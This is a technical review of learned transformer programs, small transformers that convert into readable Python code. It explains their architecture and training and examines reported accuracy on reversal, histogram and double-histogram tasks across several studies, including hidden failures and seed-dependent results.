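# Task performance of learned transformer programs on algorithmic and natural-language problems

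## What a transformer program is and how its accuracy is measured

A transformer program is a small transformer network that a script can convert, after training, into readable Python code. The conversion is exact by design, so the code gives the same answers as the network. This is possible because the architecture allows only operations that have a direct counterpart in code, which rules out much of what an ordinary transformer can do. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced the method as an alternative to the usual way of studying transformers, in which researchers analyze a trained network by hand. Manual analysis is slow and tends to give only a partial account of what the network computes.

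Most of the measurements come from a few studies. Friedman and colleagues trained programs on a toy lookup problem, seven algorithmic tasks and several language datasets. In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) changed the training procedure and both types of attention head, aiming for better accuracy from shorter code. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built the Discrete Transformer, a related design that also handles continuous quantities. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retrained the original design on a large scale and measured how often it gets a complete answer right.

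### Inside an ordinary transformer

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which are letters, digits, brackets or words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the sequence. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a feed-forward layer (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, a classifier scores every possible output for each position, and the highest-scoring one is the answer for that position.

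An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the vector at the query's position. All heads in all layers add their results to the same running vectors, often in overlapping directions, so a later head receives a mixture of earlier results. This mixing is a large part of why ordinary transformers are hard to decompile.

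*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) describes a transformer's computation in a small programming language called RASP. Its `select` operation compares every query with every key under a stated rule and returns a grid of true and false entries. For each query, `aggregate` then averages the values at the positions the grid marks true. For example, if the keys are 0, 1, 2, the queries are 1, 2, 3 and the rule is "key less than query", then query 1 selects the first position, query 2 selects the first two and query 3 selects all three. Aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 gives 10, 15, 20. Together, `select` and `aggregate` correspond to an attention head, while element-wise functions, which treat each position separately, correspond to the feed-forward layers.

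A compiler called Tracr could already convert hand-written RASP programs into transformer weights, but there was no clear way to convert an arbitrary trained transformer back into a program. Friedman and colleagues avoided this problem by training only transformers that can be converted into programs.

### The restrictions

A transformer program has separate named variables instead of the shared running vector. It starts with two categorical variables, `tokens` and `positions`, each with $k$ possible values. Most versions also have a numerical variable called `ones`, which equals 1 everywhere. Each head or feed-forward layer reads a fixed choice of variables and writes its result to a new one, without overwriting any existing variable. A network with $L$ layers and $H$ categorical heads per layer, and no other parts, therefore has $2 + LH$ variables, and a reader can look up which component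 produced each one.

A categorical attention head copies a value from exactly one position. Its matching rule, the predicate, is a $k \times k$ table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row, so each query value matches one key value (several query values may share a key value). If more than one position matches, the head takes the nearest, with a bias against the querying position itself. If none matches, it takes the first position in the sequence, which holds a special start marker. One such table cannot express a rule like "any key smaller than the query". Friedman and colleagues tried a looser table that could, and found similar accuracy but code that was harder to follow.

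A numerical attention head uses the same sort of table but adds up the values at all matching positions. In symbols, the output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j} S_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $S_{ij}$ is 1 if position $j$ matches and 0 otherwise, and $v_j$ is the value there. When the value variable is `ones`, the sum is a count. When nothing matches, it is zero. The results are always whole numbers within known bounds: a first-layer count cannot exceed the sequence length $N$, and a second-layer sum of such counts cannot exceed $N^2$. Ordinary attention averages and does not sum, so this head is a counting device that the designers put in by hand. It probably gives the architecture a head start on tasks that involve counting.

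Feed-forward layers become lookup tables, each of which reads two variables and writes one categorical variable. With $k = 8$ and categorical inputs, the table has 64 entries. A small neural network learns these entries during training, and the conversion script then runs the network on every possible input and records the outputs.

The classifier is an exception and keeps real-valued weights. Each value of a categorical variable adds a learned amount to the score of each possible answer, and a numerical variable adds its count times a learned weight. The program outputs the answer with the highest score. The extracted code therefore comes with a table of decimal weights, and even a reader who has read every rule must add up many contributions to find out why the program gave a particular answer.

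### Annealing

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, improves a model through many small adjustments, but a choice such as whether to read `tokens` or `positions` cannot be adjusted gradually. During training, the network therefore uses a weighted mixture of the options for each choice. Each option has a learned score, and a formula called the Gumbel-softmax turns these scores, plus some random noise, into weights. A temperature controls how even the weights are. Without the noise, two options with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of about 58% and 42% at a temperature of 3.0, while at 0.01 the higher-scoring option gets nearly all the weight. In a process called annealing, Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the training data, by a constant ratio at each step. At the end, they keep the highest-scoring option for each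 choice and discard the rest.

### A worked example

The smallest published transformer program solves a lookup task. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, as in `a1b2b2a`. If the final letter has occurred before, the correct output is the number that followed it, here 1; otherwise, it is a special "unknown" token. Friedman and colleagues used four letters, four numbers and sequences of up to ten tokens. The network had two layers with one categorical head each, no feed-forward layers, and a mask that let each position read only from earlier ones.

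Condensed and with plainer names, the program that came out of training amounts to this:

```
# Layer 1: copy the token one place back
def one_back(query_pos, key_pos):
    return key_pos == query_pos - 1

previous = aggregate(
    select_closest(positions, positions, one_back), tokens)

# Layer 2: find a place where the copied token is my letter
def same_letter(query_token, key_previous):
    return key_previous == query_token

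found = aggregate(
    select_closest(previous, tokens, same_letter), tokens)
```

The actual code, which Friedman and colleagues print in full, spells out each predicate case by case instead of using subtraction: position 2 matches position 1, position 3 matches position 2, and so on. On `a1b2b2a`, the first layer produces the following copies.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
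| Token | start marker | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Copied by layer 1 | – | start marker | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The token at position 7 is `a`. The second-layer head attends to position 2, the only earlier position whose copied token is `a`. The token at position 2 is 1, so the head outputs 1. `b` first occurs at position 3, so no earlier position holds a copied `b`. In that case the head attends to the start marker by default, which the classifier can map to "unknown".

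The case-by-case code also has a small flaw. Its rule for position 9 points to position 0 instead of position 8. This has no effect because position 9 is the last in a ten-token sequence, so no later position reads the copy made there.

This program scored 100% on a held-out test set. Friedman and colleagues trained five models and kept the one with the lowest loss on that same test set, so the score is not fully independent. This hardly matters on a task this small, and Lai-Dang and colleagues also report 100%, both for the original method and for their own version. The program copies the previous token and then matches on the copy, a two-step pattern that other researchers had already found in ordinary transformers and call an induction head.

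### The benchmark

Harder tests come from Weiss and colleagues, who had used seven tasks to illustrate RASP. Friedman and colleagues took over all seven.

| Task | Required output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | The sequence backwards | abbc → cbba |
| Histogram | For each token, how often it occurs | abbc → 1221 |
| Double histogram | For each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often | abbc → 2112 |
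| Sorting | The tokens in order | cbab → abbc |
| Frequency ranking | Each distinct token once, most frequent first, ties by first appearance | abbc → bac |
| Dyck-1 | For each prefix: balanced (T), still completable (P) or invalid (F) |()) → PTPTF |
| Dyck-2 | The same with two types of bracket | ({})(} → PPPTPF |

The instances are tiny, with a nominal vocabulary size and maximum length of 8 each, except on the bracket (Dyck) tasks, where the maximum length is 16. These figures include the start marker and other special tokens. Without them, inputs in Lee and colleagues' version of the benchmark contain one to six values from five symbols for sorting and reversal, one to seven values from six symbols for the histograms and frequency ranking, and fifteen brackets for the Dyck tasks.

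The 2023 recipe uses 20,000 distinct sampled inputs for each task, split into 16,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. On most tasks, each token is drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Random bracket strings become invalid almost immediately, so for the Dyck tasks, half of the samples start with a valid string and then continue at random.

Within the bounds that Lee and colleagues give, only 19,530 different sorting inputs exist, which is fewer than the recipe requires. A training set of 16,000 could cover about four fifths of them, so a high test score on sorting is weak evidence that a program implements a general method. The histogram task has 335,922 possible inputs, so its test set contains far more inputs that were not in the training set.

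Friedman and colleagues chose the size of each network by grid search, trying every combination of two or three layers, four or eight attention heads per layer, and two or four feed-forward layers in each, half of them categorical and half numerical. They ran each of the eight combinations with five seeds (random starting points), for a total of 40 runs per task. They picked the run with the best validation accuracy and reported its accuracy on the test set. The standard transformers used for comparison went through a similar search, but each could be taken from whichever training epoch scored best on validation, while a transformer program has to go through annealing to the end.

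*Learning Transformer Programs even better*, a student reproduction by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, widened the search to between one and four layers, up to 16 heads and up to eight feed-forward layers. It also introduced two tasks, adding short decimal numbers with and without letters that mark each digit's place. With the published settings, the students usually got slightly higher accuracy than the original paper reported. They also found that the original paper's best histogram model has one layer, although its stated search covered only two and three.

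Lee and colleagues adopted the wider grid and all nine tasks. The grid has 48 configurations, from four depths, four head counts and three feed-forward counts. They trained each configuration with five seeds for each task, for a total of 2,160 models. Before training, they fixed the program that generates the addition examples, which had treated a whole sum as a single token and limited the second number to one digit.

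### Why token accuracy flatters

The 2023 scores are token accuracies, the share of output positions that are correct, pooled over all test inputs. In a sorting task, an output with one wrong entry out of six gets five sixths of the credit even though the list is not correctly sorted. Lee and colleagues also report sequence accuracy, the share of inputs for which every scored position is correct.

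Token accuracy and whole-answer accuracy can differ widely. If a program gets each of seven positions right 83% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability $0.83^7$, or about 27%. The best frequency-ranking program in Lee and colleagues' grid had a token accuracy of 82.89% but got only 16.45% of whole answers right. This is lower than independent errors would produce, so its errors must be spread out, with at least one in most answers.

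Errors can also cluster. The best Dyck-2 program was right at 99.35% of positions. If errors at fifteen positions were independent, it would get about 91% of whole answers right, but it got 95.75%. This is probably because an invalid string stays invalid to the end, so one missed bracket can make several labels wrong in the same answer. Sequence accuracy therefore has to be measured, because it can't be reliably computed from token accuracy. For the 2023 programs, the original paper reports only token accuracy.

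Accuracy also depends on which positions are scored. In frequency ranking and addition, the answer is often shorter than the input, and the benchmark fills the leftover positions with a marker. The traditional scoring code includes these filler positions, so part of the score doesn't measure ranking or arithmetic.

Sequence accuracy on a sample can miss rare failures. A program that fails on one input in ten thousand will pass a random test of 2,000 inputs about four times out of five. Because the input ranges are small, Lee and colleagues could sometimes run a model on every legal input up to a stated length. In other cases they used a logic solver to search for inputs on which a program fails. They also wrote reference programs by hand within the same restrictions. If a correct reference program exists and training does not find one, the architecture is not the cause of the failure, at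 least at the sizes the reference program needs.

### Which model, and which run

A single training run yields three things to score. The soft model is the network while its choices are still mixtures of options. The hard model is the same network after each choice has collapsed to its best option, and the extracted program is the Python code written out from the hard model. The hard model and the code should agree, but Lee and colleagues test them separately rather than assume this. The soft model's accuracy can differ widely from the program's. In one of their addition runs, a soft model saved at epoch 71 got 90.50% of whole answers right, while the program extracted from that checkpoint got 14.16% exactly right. The code was scored on the answer digits alone, without filler, which if anything should have helped it.

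So a soft model's score is poor evidence about the code a person would read. The published figures come from both soft and hard models. Lee and colleagues include soft-model scores for frequency ranking in the summary of their improved models, but they ran their exhaustive checks of histogram and sorting on retrained hard models.

Reported accuracy also depends on the number of training runs. Most headline numbers in this literature come from the best run of a search, and different seeds can give very different results. On double histogram, the five baseline seeds in Lee and colleagues' experiments ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% in sequence accuracy. The best score shows what accuracy training can reach, but someone who trains a single model should expect a lower one, possibly much lower. Larger searches also raise the best score by chance alone, which affects comparisons between the 2023 results,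 from 40 runs per task, and the 2026 results, from 240.

### Two meanings of program length

Several papers report the length of the extracted programs as a rough guide to their readability. Friedman and colleagues count lines of Python, including basic library functions, after running an automatic formatter. They report the count before and after merging duplicate branches and removing unreachable ones, which shortens their best reversal program from 1,893 lines to 713 and their best histogram program from 324 to 160.

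Lai-Dang and colleagues also use the term "lines of code", but they define it as the number of active rules. Each conditional branch, return statement, selection, aggregation and operation that computes the output scores adds one. By this count, the lookup program has 107 lines with the original method and 101 with theirs. They report 859 lines for the original method's reversal program, which matches neither of the 2023 figures because the counting method differs and the model was trained separately. Only comparisons within one paper are therefore very informative.

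A program's length is a crude guide to how easy it is to understand. Oosterlaar and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines and found its logic hard to understand. Those lines did not include the classifier's weights, which determine the final answer.

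## Reversing a sequence

A very short transformer program can reverse a sequence. Training produces much longer programs, which get more than 99% of tokens right on short inputs, but at least one of them fails on an input of only three tokens.

### The short algorithm

To reverse a sequence, a program has to move each token to its mirror-image position, which depends on the sequence's length. The first token moves to position 4 in a four-token input and to position 6 in a six-token input. The program therefore has to determine where the sequence ends. The benchmark makes this easier by putting an end marker after the last token, in addition to the usual start marker.

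Friedman and colleagues give a solution, adapted from Weiss and colleagues, that needs two layers with one attention head each. With plainer names, it looks like this:

```
# Layer 1, attention: find the end marker, copy its position
end = aggregate(
    select(tokens, tokens, key_is_end_marker), positions)

# Layer 1, lookup table: compute the mirror position
mirror = end - positions

# Layer 2, attention: copy the token at the mirror position
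output = aggregate(
    select(positions, mirror, equal), tokens)
```

On the input `bacd`, the end marker is at position 5, so the first head writes a 5 at every position. The remaining steps give:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start marker | b | a | c | d | end marker |
| Copied by the first head | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mirror position | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
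| Copied by the second head | end marker | d | c | a | b | start marker |

Positions 1 to 4 now hold `dcab`, the correct answer.

Each step fits the restrictions on transformer programs. Every row of the first head's predicate selects the end marker. A lookup table does the subtraction, with one entry for each pair of end position and current position. The second head's predicate matches each number with itself. Each head finds exactly one match, so the tie-breaking rule is never needed and nothing has to be counted. The method works at any length for which the position variable has enough values. Lee and colleagues built a reference program that uses the same method, also with two layers and one categorical head per layer.

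### What training finds instead

The best reversal program in the 2023 search had a token accuracy of 99.79%. It has 24 attention heads and six lookup tables, divided equally among three layers, while the short algorithm needs only two heads and one table. Even after pruning, its code is 713 lines long. Even the smallest networks in the search had room for the short algorithm.

The counting heads contribute little, which makes sense for a task that involves no counting. When Friedman and colleagues repeated the search with only categorical variables, the best program reached 99.75%, again with three layers of eight heads.

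*Learning Transformer Programs* doesn't trace how the learned reversal program works, but it gives an overview of what heads read in programs for the benchmark tasks. In the first layer, most categorical heads use `positions` as both query and key, and copy `tokens`. For each position, such a head always copies from the same place. For example, it might always give position 1 the token from position 6, which is correct only for six-token inputs. A program could collect several such copies and use other clues about the input's length to choose between them. If the reversal program works this way, that would explain much of its size. It would also explain why the approach succeeds on short inputs, since position 1 has only six possible sources when there are at most six ordinary tokens.

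The test set can't distinguish such a patchwork from a general method, because reversal has as few possible inputs as sorting. However, if only ordinary tokens count toward the score, a token accuracy of 99.79% means that at least 98.7% of whole answers are correct. This is because each wrong answer contains at least one wrong token, and no answer has more than six ordinary tokens.

Lai-Dang and colleagues got a token accuracy of 99.74% when they trained the original design themselves. Better training raised this to 99.99% and shortened the program from 859 lines to 779, by their count of active rules. They also tested a version with more flexible categorical heads, which rank possible matches by a learned score instead of using a yes-or-no table. It scored 100.00% with 808 lines, though both programs were still long.

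### The palindrome failure

The best reversal program in Lee and colleagues' grid had a token accuracy of 99.96% and a sequence accuracy of 99.79%, so about one answer in 500 was wrong. (The sequence accuracy matches the 2023 token accuracy only by coincidence.) The two scores suggest that a wrong answer usually contained only one wrong token. This program is even larger than the 2023 one. It has four layers, each with 16 heads and four lookup tables, for a total of 64 heads and 16 tables.

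The program fails on the input 3 1 3, for example. This is a palindrome, so the correct output is the same as the input, but the program returns 3 3 3. It has the correct middle token, 1, in its `tokens` variable, but the classifier's total score is highest for 3. Lee and colleagues do not trace which scores are responsible.

This program does well overall, but its listed failures are on inputs of three and four ordinary tokens, although it was trained on inputs of up to six. A likely reason is that there are so few short inputs. With five symbols, only 125 three-token inputs exist, compared with 15,625 six-token inputs. If a program learns separate rules for separate lengths, a training set of distinct inputs contains few examples for learning the short-input rules, and errors on short inputs hardly affect the average score. The short algorithm does not have this weakness, because it applies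 the same three steps at every length.

### Setting parts of the solution by hand

To investigate why training does not find the short algorithm, Friedman and colleagues gave a network part of the solution at the start and trained the rest. They used a two-layer network and a harder version of the task, with a vocabulary size and maximum length of 16. They trained each version of the network for 100 epochs instead of the usual 250, with three seeds.

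They could set five parts of the solution by hand:

- the variables that the first head reads (its query, key and value);
- the first head's predicate, which points every token to the end marker;
- the two variables that the lookup table reads;
- the variables that the second head reads;
- the second head's predicate, which matches equal numbers.

In every run, training determined the contents of the lookup table and the classifier's weights, so the network had to learn the subtraction itself. The table below gives the token accuracy of the resulting programs.

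| Parts with a random start | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 23.2% | 23.6% | 24.1% |
| None of the five | 99.9% | 99.9% | 80.8% |
| First head's variables | 35.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% |
| First head's predicate | 99.1% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| Lookup table's variables | 95.1% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| Second head's variables | 17.1% | 13.7% | 20.2% |
| Second head's predicate | 37.9% | 40.3% | 18.5% |

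When all five parts started at random values, the network got about 24% of tokens right. That is better than the roughly 8% expected from guessing among the 13 ordinary symbols, but the network did not learn to reverse a sequence. When all five parts were initially set by hand, two of the three seeds reached 99.9% and the third ended at 80.8%, so even a start this close to the solution does not guarantee success. Training could still change the hand-set values, and annealing can make a network lose accuracy late in training, a problem that is clearer in the addition task.

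Randomly initializing the lookup table's variables did little harm. All three seeds reached 94% to 95% token accuracy, which Friedman and colleagues count as a success. This result is weaker than it sounds. The longest inputs have 14 ordinary tokens, so if errors were independent, 95% token accuracy would mean that only about half of those answers were entirely correct.

The network did worst when only the second head's variables started out random. All three seeds scored below every run in which all five parts were random. A nearly complete solution can therefore be a worse starting point than a fully random one. The first head was already set up to find the end marker, but this does not help unless the second head reads the result. A fully random network can instead learn a cruder method that uses both heads.

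### Does the table support the paper's conclusion?

Friedman and colleagues conclude that the network fails to learn the correct solution if even one component of either attention layer starts at random. Their table supports this for three of the four attention components, but not for the first head's predicate. When only that predicate started at random, the three seeds reached 99.1%, 83.9% and 78.2%, close to the 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8% they reached when no component did. If the second set of results counts as a success, it is hard to call the first a failure. With three seeds each, the experiment can't show whether the random predicate did any harm.

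The first predicate may be easier to learn because training can correct it one row at a time. Each row sets which token one kind of token attends to, and the correct choice is always the end marker. If the row for `b` is wrong, only positions holding a `b` get the wrong end position. Fixing that row immediately improves the score, whatever the other rows contain.

A partly correct second predicate helps less, because it has to match the numbers that the lookup table produces, and the network is still learning that table. Until the two agree, the second head copies the wrong tokens, so a small improvement in either one may not help.

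The same problem probably affects the choice of variables. The first head only has to choose between `tokens` and `positions` for its query, key and value, which gives only eight combinations. Even with everything else in place, gradient descent did not get above 44.1% with any of the three seeds. The likely cause is that a wrong choice makes the later steps useless, and the network then adapts to it. Friedman and colleagues similarly suggest that attention layers get stuck in local minima, where every small change makes the result worse even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. The number of options is not the cause, since the same training procedure learned to subtract correctly, using a table with up to 256 entries, in the runs that reached 99.9%.

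The experiment gives good evidence that the search, not the architecture, is at fault here. The same two-layer network can hold an almost perfect program, and training can complete it from a good start but did not find it from a random one. The experiment used only three seeds per version and a shortened training run, so it does not show that a random start always fails. Larger networks and longer training helped somewhat, but at this size the best program from the full search still got only 48.19% of tokens right.

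## Counting: histogram and double histogram

Transformer programs have a component that counts, so the histogram task has an even shorter solution than reversal, and training finds it almost every time. Training did not find the short solution to reversal from a random start. Training is much less reliable on the double histogram, a count of counts, where the accuracy of runs that differ only in their seed can vary by more than 60 percentage points.

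The histogram gives how often each token occurs, and the double histogram gives how many distinct tokens occur equally often. For the input 1 5 1 2, the answers are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Histogram | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Double histogram | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The token 1 occurs twice and no other token does, so its double-histogram value is 1. The tokens 5 and 2 occur once each, so both have a value of 2.

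### Counting with one head

With plainer names, the counting step in a trained histogram program looks like this:

```
def same_token(query_token, key_token):
    return key_token == query_token

count = aggregate_sum(
    select(tokens, tokens, same_token), ones)
```

`select` marks every position that holds the same token as the querying position, and `aggregate_sum` adds 1 for each mark. At each 1 in the example, the head marks positions 1 and 3 and outputs 2. The extracted code lists the matching key for each query token, such as a key of 4 for a query of 4. As with the first head's predicate in reversal, the model can probably learn this table one row at a time.

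The classifier then has to turn the count into an answer label, and it can do so without a lookup table. If the count is $n$, suppose that label $c$ gets the score

$$2cn - c^2 = n^2 - (n-c)^2.$$

This is highest when $c = n$. The first term is a weight times the count, and the `ones` variable can supply the constant. Lee and colleagues wrote a reference program that is almost as small, with one layer, one numerical head and a lookup table from counts to labels.

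An ordinary transformer needs an extra step to count because its attention only averages. In RASP, Weiss and colleagues count with an operation called `selector_width`. A transformer can implement this by attending equally to the start marker and all $n$ matches. Each then has a weight of $1/(n+1)$, from which a feed-forward layer can recover $n$. Standard transformers generally outperformed the learned programs, except on the histogram tasks. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the programs' ready-made counting head may be the reason for this exception.

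Reported scores on the plain histogram are all high. The best 2023 program reached 100.0% token accuracy, and Oosterlaar and colleagues got 100% from the smallest network in their search, which has a single numerical head. Lai-Dang and colleagues report 99.94% for the original method, with 199 active rules, and 99.95% for their own, with 189. In *Reproduction Blog*, a second student group, Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues, got 99.95% at the published settings and 99.93% after doubling the vocabulary size and maximum length to 16.

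### Counting without numerical heads

When Friedman and colleagues allowed only categorical variables, the best histogram score fell from 100.0% to 83.20% and the best double-histogram score from 98.40% to 55.89%. For comparison, on random seven-token inputs, always answering 2 would get about 40% of positions right for histogram, and always answering 1 would get about 37% right for double histogram.

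Categorical heads can be used to compute the histogram even though they can't add. Seven heads could copy the tokens at positions 1 to 7 to every position, and seven lookup tables could compare each copy with the local token. The classifier adds up contributions, so it could do the counting with the formula above. This takes two layers and fits within the largest network in the search, which has eight heads and four tables per layer. The drop to 83.20% is therefore at least partly a failure of training, as with reversal.

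This trick does not work for the double histogram, because a later head has to compare the counts at different positions. Each count must therefore exist as a variable before the classifier runs.

### A perfect test score and a wrong answer

The histogram program that Lee and colleagues examined most closely has four layers, each with two heads and two lookup tables. It got every whole answer right on its sampled test set. A logic solver then found that it fails on an input of seven copies of the token 4, where it returns a 6 at every position instead of a 7.

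The head counts correctly. It matches 4 with 4, marks all seven positions and outputs 7 at each of them. The error comes from the table of classifier weights, which has one column for each possible answer. The columns are labeled 1 to 6, so the program cannot return 7. The conversion script takes these labels from the training data, where no example had 7 as an answer.

Such examples are very rare. Of the $6^7 = 279{,}936$ sequences of seven tokens over six symbols, only six, one for each symbol, require a 7, which is one in 46,656. Even if all 20,000 examples in a dataset had seven tokens, the expected number of these sequences would be 0.43, and 0.04 in a test set of 2,000. Real datasets also contain shorter inputs, which lowers both numbers. The 2023 histogram program was learned from data sampled in the same kind of way, so it more likely than not has the same gap, despite its score of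 100.0%.

Someone who read only the attention code would correctly conclude that the program counts well, and might then trust its answers. To find the fault, they would also have to read the header of the weight file.

### Repairing the histogram

Lee and colleagues also ran a second baseline model, of the same size but with a different seed, on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven tokens. It failed on 42 of them:

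| Highest count in the input | Inputs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 335,700 | 0 |
| 6 | 216 | 36 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |

A missing label 7 can explain at most six of these failures, because label 6 was available. A likely cause of the other 36 is a shortage of training examples. If all inputs were equally likely, a training set of 16,000 would contain only about ten with a count of six, leaving few examples for learning the boundary between 5 and 6. Each symbol also has exactly 36 inputs in which it appears six times, so the model may mishandle six copies of one particular symbol, although this can't be determined from the published totals.

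The 42 failures amount to one input in 8,000, so a random test of 2,000 inputs would usually miss them all.

Lee and colleagues changed the training data to repair the model. Their new generator builds a high-count input 45% of the time and samples naturally otherwise. In 60% of the high-count inputs, all tokens are identical, and in the rest, one token fills at least half of the positions. This adds the label 7 and many more examples of count six. They retrained the whole model with five seeds, and all five hard models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

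Memorization can't explain this result, since a training set of this size covers only a small part of the range. But the retrained models may well have seen all six inputs that repeat one token seven times, so their success on those six is weaker evidence of generalization.

One of the retrained programs shows how the classifier now separates 6 from 7. On seven copies of 4, one head counts 7 at each position, and another adds up these counts over the matching positions to get $7 \times 7 = 49$. At the first position, the scores for the two labels are:

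| Contribution | Label 6 | Label 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count, 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of counts, 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The count favors the wrong label, but its square outweighs it. With six copies, the count would be 6 and its square 36. If everything else stayed the same, the totals would be about 25.9 for label 6 and 17.7 for label 7, so the program would correctly answer 6. The baseline programs also contain both operations, so retraining only had to change how they weigh counts that were already correct.

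### What the double histogram requires

Weiss and colleagues solve the double histogram by first computing the histogram and then marking the first occurrence of each token. For each position, they count only the marked positions that have the same histogram value, so a token that occurs three times counts once.

A head in a transformer program can test only one key variable, so it can't directly ask for "same count and first occurrence". A small detour avoids the marks. If $d$ distinct tokens occur $n$ times each, then $dn$ positions have a count of $n$. A program can therefore count the positions with the same histogram value and divide by that value:

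| Token | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram value | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Positions with the same value | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quotient | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Double histogram takes two layers, each with one numerical head and one lookup table. The first table converts the first head's count into a categorical variable that the second head can match. The second table divides the second head's count by the first head's. Only 15 pairs of counts can occur in inputs of up to seven tokens drawn from six symbols.

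### A learned rule of thumb

Friedman and colleagues show part of a learned program for the double-histogram task. A numerical head counts the occurrences of each token, and a lookup table maps counts of 0 or 1 to 4 and higher counts to 0, where 4 and 0 are arbitrary labels. The classifier weights favor the answers 1 and 2 over larger ones for a repeated token, and answers above 1 for a token that occurs once.

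The rule works because inputs are short. If a token takes up many positions, there is little room for another token to occur equally often. Over all seven-token inputs, the correct answers have this distribution:

| Occurrences of the token | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 24% | 40% | 15% | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 45% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
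| 4 or more | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a seven-token input, a token that occurs four times can't share its count with another token, because the two would need eight positions. The rule is therefore sound for frequent tokens, but it often doesn't determine the answer for tokens that occur once or twice. A program that used only each token's own count and always gave the most likely answer would be right at about 55% of positions in these inputs. The rule would also be weaker on longer inputs, since more tokens could share a high count.

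### Can anyone reproduce the score?

Several groups have trained the original design on the double histogram at the benchmark's standard size, and their results differ widely. Another study, the Princeton student paper *Modular Counts, Smarter Programs* by Menon and Beloglazov, added two counting modules to the design and trained every version with the same single seed.

| Study | Model | Accuracy |
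|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Original, best of 40 runs | 98.40% |
| Oosterlaar and colleagues | Original, published settings, best of five seeds | 99.67% |
| Oosterlaar and colleagues | Original, wider search | 99.99% |
| Lee and colleagues | Original, best of 240 runs | 98.41% |
| Menon and Beloglazov | Original, one seed | 99.88% |
| Menon and Beloglazov | With both added modules, one seed | 82.17% |
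| Sochirca and colleagues | Original, published settings | 64.11% |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Original, retrained | 66.78% |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Score-based heads | 79.68% |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues | Full modified method | 91.81% |

These are token accuracies, except possibly Menon and Beloglazov's. They call theirs sequence accuracy, but they probably measured token accuracy too, because they report 73% on frequency ranking, a task where the best program in Lee and colleagues' much larger search got only 16.45% of whole answers right.

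Lai-Dang and colleagues present the rise from 66.78% to 91.81% as one of their main gains. The lower figure comes from their own rerun of the original method, which had reached 98.40% in 2023, higher than their improved result. They report no spread across seeds, so the rerun may have scored low because of an unlucky seed.

Their training set was smaller, with 10,000 examples instead of 16,000, but this probably does not explain the low baseline, because Sochirca and colleagues got between 63% and 68% at the standard size when they varied the dataset from 5,000 to 100,000 examples. They attribute the task's erratic results to high sensitivity to randomness. The two groups' scores for the original method also agree to the second decimal on reversal (99.74%) and sorting (99.98%). Perhaps both ran the published code with the same default seed, in which case their low double-histogram scores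 would both come from that one unlucky seed.

Lai-Dang and colleagues also argue from the code, which shrank from 586 active rules to 513. They compare two second-layer heads. In their program, one head sends positions 0, 3 and 4 to position 7, and positions 1, 2 and 5 to position 6, while the baseline's version needs more separate cases. The new rule is shorter, but neither rule has an obvious role in counting, since the answer does not depend on token positions. The comparison shows that the code is more compact, but not that the program came closer to a general method.

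Menon and Beloglazov's main result has a similar weakness, since it comes from an experiment with one seed. With the vocabulary size and maximum length both at 16, the original design scored 50.89%, and a version that also receives running counts of earlier tokens scored 98.14%. Adding their other module as well lowered the score to 65.64%. At the standard size, the two modules together lowered it from 99.88% to 82.17%. The modules may interfere with each other, as they propose, but seed variation would also produce large jumps in both directions, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

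### Accuracy lost in annealing

Lee and colleagues' five baseline seeds ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% in sequence accuracy. They tried to improve these results with better data, as they had for the histogram. They requested 100,000 examples, allowed up to eight ordinary tokens and controlled how often each maximum count occurred. For example, 5% of the inputs were to have a token that occurs at least five times, compared with about 1% of random seven-token inputs. The networks were large, with 16 heads and eight lookup tables in each of four layers, and were trained for 300 epochs.

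All five soft models learned the task, each reaching a sequence accuracy above 99.89% at some point in training. Four lost accuracy as the temperature fell, and the final programs scored 32.0%, 77.3%, 92.1%, 96.9% and 100%.

Neither the data nor the network's size was the main obstacle. A soft model can depend on a blend of several variables, and later components learn to use that blend. When annealing forces a head to read just one variable, the input to the later components changes, and they may no longer work. The soft models' peak scores barely predict this failure, since they were nearly identical for the seeds that ended at 32.0% and 100%.

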